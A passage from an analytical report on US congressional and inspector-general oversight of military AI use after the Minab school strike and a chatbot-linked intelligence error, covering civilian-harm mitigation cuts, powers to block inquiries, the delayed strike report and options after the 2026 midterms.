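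Other weaknesses also predate Hegseth. In a November 2024 evaluation, the DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, recommended that the AI office complete the implementation plan required by a 2023 strategy. The AI office then showed that it had done so. At a May 2025 hearing, Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, said the department often had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

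GAO recommended that the department give the council a formal charter and address the staff shortage, and the department agreed to both. It had done neither by October 22, only eight days after publication. The officials' doubt that they would fill the vacant posts is a stronger reason for skepticism than this short delay. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations, including one to define which offices are responsible for which AI work.

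These findings support the senators' view of the department's priorities, but they don't explain either error. Ten specialists at headquarters would not have reviewed individual targets or intelligence reports. They could have pressed for better training on Maven or a common rule for chatbots, but it is unclear whether commands would have complied.

### Cuts to civilian harm mitigation

The safeguard most closely connected to Minab was the department's plan for civilian harm mitigation, not an AI rule. The department adopted the plan in August 2022, a year after the Kabul drone strike. Civilian harm mitigation means preventing, investigating and learning from harm to civilians. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. The law also requires the department to have a policy on civilian casualties and to operate a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence,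 which advises commands. The department issued the policy, Instruction 3000.17, in 2023.

In a May 2026 evaluation, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the department had made progress by February 2025 but had not fully met any of the 11 objectives by the deadline. In February 2025, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each sent Hegseth proposals to eliminate or greatly shrink the center. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the work stopped anyway. The Army ended funding for a database on civilian harm and for instructors who trained officers to challenge assumptions about targets. One official said a command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy.

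Two of the stalled objectives were meant to prevent errors like the one at Minab. One was to reduce misidentified targets and the biases that cause them. The other was to give targeting staff better knowledge of the civilians around a target, with analysis from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the reported source of the outdated coordinates. The inspector general found that commands lacked intelligence products that used this knowledge.

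The sources agree that staffing fell, but the size of the cuts is less certain. Unnamed people told the Los Angeles Times that Hegseth had cut several teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten to one. In a July letter, Democrats also cited a figure of around 90 percent, from a March ProPublica report (Office of Rep. Crow, 2026). The inspector general confirmed that the department had "lost or reassigned many" of these personnel, but gave no percentage.

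A former chief of harm assessments at the center told The Intercept (2026) that the evaluation was a "whitewash" that played down the damage. The Intercept also suggested that the abandoned database could have helped verify reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, which the top US commander in the war said he had no way to corroborate. That suggestion probably overstates the loss, since the inspector general found that the database was still unusable in testing.

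Slow hiring had already delayed the plan, and its steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024, the month of its last known meeting.

The department denied breaking the law. Elbridge Colby, its policy chief, replied that the center still had full-time staff and that he saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. He said that a review of the center would be complete by the end of January 2026 and a review of the policy by the end of the year. In July, the Democrats wrote that the review of the center was overdue. They also asked whether Central Command had finished its new regulation on civilian harm before it went to war. The regulation was a draft in February 2025, but the command had issued earlier policies on preventing and investigating civilian casualties in 2016 and 2018.

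No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the school site, according to the officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, so omitting one may not have broken any rule. A review would normally have included mapping the civilian surroundings of the target, which is a good way to find outdated data. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised questions about this site. The inspector general's evaluation does not cover the strike because its fieldwork ended five months earlier.

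A review could still have depended on having enough staff. If checking a target takes an hour, one person working 40 hours a week would need 25 weeks to check 1,000 targets, and ten people would need two and a half weeks. But the officials also said planners had decided not to involve the civilian-harm team, so even a team of ten would not have seen the target file.

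## What inspectors general and Congress can establish

An inspector general could ask who kept the civilian-harm team out of the planning for Minab and which headquarters released the report on the ship. But Hegseth and Clayton each have the legal power to forbid such an inquiry, which is why the senators wrote to them and asked for unrestricted access.

### The right to see records and the power to block

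Federal law gives inspectors general timely access to all agency records on the programs they oversee, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 5, §406*. The Pentagon's inspector general decides which audits and investigations to carry out. No senator can order one, although Congress can require a review by passing a law.

Inspectors general often agree when lawmakers request an investigation. Steven Stebbins, then the Pentagon's acting inspector general, took up the Signal case after Wicker and Reed asked him to, Good Morning America reported. On July 15, 2026, lawmakers wrote directly to the current inspector general, Platte B. Moring III, to raise concerns about officers whom Hegseth had reportedly removed from promotion lists (Senator Schatz's office, 2026). Warner, Reed and Coons wrote instead to the officials who could hinder an inspector general's investigation.

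The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* puts the Pentagon's inspector general under the defense secretary's "authority, direction, and control" whenever an inquiry needs information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence or certain other secret matters. Hegseth, as secretary, may then stop the inquiry, withhold the information or prevent a subpoena if he determines that national security requires it.

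Both incidents fall within this exception because the target file for the Minab school was part of an operational plan and the ship report was an intelligence product. An inspector could probably study training records or chatbot contracts without access to protected information, but not the two errors themselves.

Clayton has a similar power over the inspector general of the intelligence community, under the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*.

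| | Pentagon inspector general | Intelligence community inspector general |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block an inquiry | Defense secretary | Director of National Intelligence |
| Grounds | "National security interests", if the inquiry needs protected information | "Vital national security interests" |
| Notice to Congress | Inspector general reports the block within 30 days; secretary gives reasons within 30 more | Director gives reasons within seven days |
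| Limit on subpoenas | None for the testimony of federal employees | None for the records of government bodies |

If Hegseth blocked an inquiry, Congress might wait two months for his explanation. He would send it to the armed services committees, among others, while Clayton would explain any block of his own to the intelligence committees. Reed and Warner sit on the Senate committees concerned, so neither Hegseth nor Clayton could lawfully keep a block secret from them. But the law doesn't require anyone to tell the public.

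The power to block an inquiry has a reasonable justification, because an investigator's questions during a war could expose a source or a plan still in use. But the official who decides whether to block an inquiry may also be the one whose policies the inspector wants to examine. There is no public sign that Hegseth or Clayton has blocked an inquiry into either incident.

The Pentagon's inspector general can subpoena testimony from people outside the government, such as Palantir employees or former officers, and can ask a court to enforce the subpoena. This power doesn't cover serving officers and analysts, so the inspector general has to rely on department rules and on their superiors to make them cooperate. This usually works, because a junior analyst has little choice when a commander orders cooperation.

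An inspector general's inquiry works less well when it involves the most senior officials. In the Signal inquiry, Hegseth refused an interview, would not hand over his phone and supplied only a couple of screenshots, according to anonymous sources cited by LaFond of Talking Points Memo. The inspector general could still reach a conclusion because the messages were already public.

The intelligence community's inspector general has some stronger rights. Officials cannot refuse access to records merely because of their classification level, and the director must take action, up to dismissal, against employees who fail to cooperate. These rights could help in the ship case if the intercepts came from an intelligence agency's database.

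That case could fall under both inspectors general, who might disagree over which of them should investigate. The law requires them to settle such disputes between themselves. If they can't, they must refer the dispute to the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the department concerned, in this case Clayton and Hegseth.

### Hegseth's overhaul of the inspector general system

President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and those of other agencies in January 2025 (Shane, 2025, *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings*). In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken the law by failing to give Congress notice and reasons, but did not reinstate the inspectors. Stebbins ran the Pentagon inspector general's office until Moring took over.

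Hegseth announced his changes to the complaint system on September 30, 2025, in a speech to generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia. The Signal inquiry into his own conduct was still open. He said the inspector general had been "weaponized", and complained that unfounded accusations left officers in limbo and derailed their careers. He then issued a memo on "timeliness, transparency, and due process" in administrative investigations, with several new rules:

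- Someone must assess whether a complaint is credible within seven duty days.
- Investigators must send the accused person a written update every 14 days, including the next steps.
- Investigators may not take up a complaint about events more than a year old without "new compelling evidence".
- Promotions and new assignments continue during an investigation, except in "limited circumstances".

The grievance behind these rules is fair. An officer may miss a promotion before investigators clear them, and anyone under investigation has good reason to want an end date.

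Robert Garcia and Adam Smith, the senior Democrats on the House oversight and armed services committees, objected in a November letter that regular updates on an investigator's next steps could help the accused pressure witnesses or destroy evidence (House Oversight Democrats, 2025). Hegseth had not specified who would assess credibility, or whether an unfinished assessment would count against the complaint. He had also signaled in a separate memo that he wanted to end anonymous complaints. In *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*, Newhouse (2025) reported that lawmakers of both parties feared a chilling effect on whistleblowers.

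The new rules would not directly prevent a review of military AI, because they cover investigations of individual conduct and an inspector general would probably examine a command's use of chatbots through a program evaluation. Hegseth addressed his memo to the heads of the military departments, and Garcia and Smith had to ask how far it applied to the services' own inspectors general.

The greater danger is that fewer people will come forward. The senators want to know about undisclosed AI failures, and the people most likely to know of one are the analysts and officers who saw it happen. They might hesitate to file a complaint under their own names, particularly since Hegseth's memo mentions prosecution for false statements in discussing repeat complainants. The one-year limit also means that a complaint about an individual's conduct in the Minab strike would have to arrive by the end of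 February 2027, unless it came with new evidence that officials considered compelling.

Even so, the inspector general's office has kept publishing findings that embarrass the department. It criticized Hegseth over Signal two months after his speech, and in May 2026 it reported the failures in civilian harm mitigation. This record is the best reason to think an inquiry into the two AI cases could be honest if Hegseth allowed it.

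### Reviews already under way

No inspector general appears to have announced an inquiry in response to the senators' letter. But several reviews of military AI, including one of Maven, were already complete or under way when the senators wrote it.

On February 10, 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general issued a classified evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery and maps, had integrated Maven. The war began 18 days later. The evaluation's title appears in *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (DoW Office of Inspector General, 2026), a June 29 memo announcing a check on which earlier recommendations remained open.

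The reported failures at Minab included outdated imagery. If the evaluators warned about old data in Maven, the department had that warning before the strike. But only the report's title is public, and the evaluators may have looked at budgets, staffing or software contracts instead. Members of Congress with the right clearances could read the report to find out.

The follow-up is narrower than its name suggests, covering recommendations from five earlier reports, two of which are about quantum technologies. The evaluators planned to work at three Pentagon offices and the geospatial agency. They did not list Central Command, which carried out the Minab strike, or Special Operations Command Pacific. They reserved the right to add locations and revise their objective, so they could extend the work to both commands without starting again. Under the current plan, however, they would check whether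 officials had carried out the earlier recommendations and would have no reason to examine the records on a particular target.

A joint review by the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, comes closer to the ship case. Defense Daily's *DoD and NSA Inspectors General to Evaluate NSA Use of AI/ML* quotes an August 6 notice saying they would assess whether the NSA was bringing AI into signals intelligence "in accordance with" existing guidance. The chatbot in the ship case used signals intelligence, but the analyst worked for a special operations command, which the review might not cover. The review could also find that the NSA followed its guidance even if that guidance left out the necessary check.

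In November the Pentagon's inspector general opened a large audit of contracts, loans and equity stakes, including deals for AI, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which cites Bloomberg. The auditors will examine whether officials followed the law and guarded against improper influence. In August, senators had raised similar concerns about companies with ties to the Trump family in *Letter to DoD IG re Corruption in Pentagon Awards Process* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, but there is no public evidence that their request led to the audit. The audit may reveal how the department chose its AI suppliers, but is unlikely to reveal how an analyst used one supplier's product on a particular day.

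### The unreleased Minab report

The Pentagon has already collected much of the evidence on the school strike. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also cites a July CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike. Lawmakers publicly demanded the investigation's findings on July 13, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, Reuters, 2026).

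By October, officials had told Bloomberg that the report on the Iran school strike had been nearly complete for several months. Bloomberg's story, published in The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, cites unnamed sources who said Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon staff they intended to hold the report until after the election at the earliest. Bloomberg had also reported that investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing and there were "no updates to announce at this time".

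The two accounts don't quite contradict each other. Investigators can finish their work before lawyers and senior officers finish reviewing the text, and the Pentagon can count that review as part of the investigation. Bloomberg also noted that no one had made a final decision about timing. The Pentagon has not said what work remains.

No release had been reported by early December, a month after the election. This suggests that the election was not the only reason for the delay, if it was a reason at all. The Pentagon may still be negotiating what to declassify, or its leaders may dislike the findings.

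Another investigation from the same war is a useful comparison. On March 1, the day after the Minab strike, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Army gave the families its report of nearly 400 pages, and The Associated Press obtained a copy on December 2, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The Army had blacked out names and left more than 50 pages blank.

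The Kuwait report also took about nine months to come out, which makes the delay over Minab look less unusual. But it shows that the military can share a redacted report on a sensitive wartime event before the conflict is resolved, so secrecy alone doesn't explain why the Minab report hasn't come out. The Army did have an obligation to American families that the Pentagon may not feel toward Iranian ones.

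The Kuwait report also shows why critics want an investigation from outside the chain of command. The Army concluded that "every effort" had been made to protect the soldiers, although some of those soldiers had described shortcomings in sworn statements. The families and a whistleblower have asked for an outside investigation. Even if the Pentagon publishes its Minab report, an inspector general could usefully check the conclusions against the evidence investigators collected.

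### What the defense bill would require

Congress has tried to use the annual defense policy bill to force the release of the Minab report. The House Armed Services Committee's version includes a provision by Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, that would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft is also meant to compel release of the report, along with other investigations of civilian harm.

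Under the House wording, the 30 days begin only when the report is complete, and the Pentagon says the investigation is ongoing. Officials could comply for years without delivering a report by never declaring the work finished. A fixed calendar date, with an interim report if necessary, would close this gap. The House version would also send the report to a committee, which would not by itself make any of it public.

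The final bill was still unsettled in early December. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that negotiators had not agreed on a common text by mid-November and describes the bill's future as uncertain. On December 5, Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reported continuing disputes over other parts of the bill. Neither the Minab provisions nor the proposed extension of Directive 3000.09 to mission planning is law yet. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new session begins on January 3, 2027, it will have to start again with a new one.

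### Letters without subpoenas

The September letter was one of many that year. In March, Elizabeth Warren, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and 44 other senators pressed Hegseth for a full investigation of the strike and accountability for those responsible, according to Capitol Releases. They were 46 of the 47 members of the Democratic caucus. They wanted the department to investigate itself, while the September signers wanted an inspector general to investigate, perhaps because no answer had been published after six months.

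Warren (2026), a July 6 letter to Hegseth, came closest to the technical questions. Warren asked whether the department used AI at any stage of selecting targets, which tools it used, and how it checked the accuracy of the targeting information they generated. She also asked what tests it ran to compare models from different suppliers. She requested unclassified answers by July 20 and complained that earlier requests from Congress had brought no details about the AI contracts. She wrote to the heads of seven technology companies the same day, according to MeriTalk's *Warren Seeks AI Contract Details From Pentagon, Tech Firms*.

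She had no means of making Hegseth answer her questions, but the answers would provide more useful evidence than a general demand for accountability. A description of the accuracy checks would show whether the department compares old target records with new images, and test results would show whether anyone had measured how often a model misreads a document.

On October 8, more than 70 Democratic lawmakers sent Hegseth another letter about civilian casualties in Iran, including those at the school. Three weeks later, Garcia and Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Trump. They cited the school and the ship but focused on Trump's reported conversation with the chatbot Grok about the capture of Maduro. Wilkinson reported that they wanted a briefing by November 11 on AI records, supplier contracts, security and any past incidents involving chatbots. It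 is unclear whether the White House gave one.

The request about records could be the most valuable part of the senators' letter. The National Archives has told agencies to keep AI prompts and outputs when staff rely on them for decisions or official business, but each agency judges when that applies. A military headquarters might treat an exchange with a chatbot as temporary notes and let the software delete it. In the ship case, an order to preserve that exchange would be more urgent than a hearing.

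### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. According to The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress’s Key Committees* (2026), they will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats, counting two independents who vote with them. They had won at least 255 of the 435 House seats by November 12.

All three signers will return. Ajker Patrika's *Democrats Regain US Senate Control Flipping Key Republican Strongholds* (2026) reported that Warner had kept his seat in Virginia. Reed's and Coons's seats stayed Democratic too, since the party gained nine Republican seats and rose from 47 to 56 without losing any of its own. Both men are in line for new posts:

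- Reed is likely to chair the Armed Services Committee, which he led from 2021 to 2025.
- Coons is the leading contender to chair the Foreign Relations Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If he takes that post, another Democrat will run the subcommittee that handles the defense budget.
- Warner chaired the Intelligence Committee when Democrats last controlled the Senate, and by custom its senior Democrat would do so again.

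In the House, Smith is likely to chair the Armed Services Committee, Garcia the Oversight Committee and Raskin the Judiciary Committee. The people who wrote many of the unanswered letters would then control the committees that can demand a response. The committee appointments were still only expected at the end of November, and The National's *Who's in and who's out of US foreign policy circles* (2026) cautioned soon after the election that they could change.

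A committee chair can open an inquiry without a vote of the full chamber. In recent practice, the chair of House Oversight has needed only to consult the committee's senior minority member before turning a voluntary request into a subpoena, according to The National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). The House must adopt its rules for the new session in January, but its new majority has little reason to weaken this power.

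Congressional subpoenas would fill some of the gaps in an inspector general's authority. A committee could summon serving officials and demand the internal Minab report, and the defense secretary's power to stop an inspector general does not extend to committees. Members could take classified testimony in closed session. They could also question representatives of Palantir and the Pentagon at the same hearing about who was responsible for detecting outdated intelligence.

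Congressional subpoenas are difficult to enforce. Officials can refuse one by claiming executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal deliberations confidential. Congress can hold them in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it answers to the same president. In 2012 the Republican-controlled House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt for withholding documents about a failed gun-trafficking operation. The department declined to prosecute him, and the resulting lawsuit lasted until 2019. A similar dispute over the Minab report could last beyond Trump's presidency.

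A law that strengthened inspectors general or required source checks for AI-assisted intelligence would face a veto unless Trump supported it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 35 in the House.

The new majority can apply pressure more quickly by holding up the president's nominees in the Senate or attaching conditions to money the Pentagon wants. Hegseth asked Congress on December 5 to approve a $1.5 trillion defense budget, with more support for autonomous systems and what he called "superintelligence". If lawmakers haven't settled that request by January, Democrats could make some of the money conditional on the release of the Minab report and on access for inspectors general to both cases.
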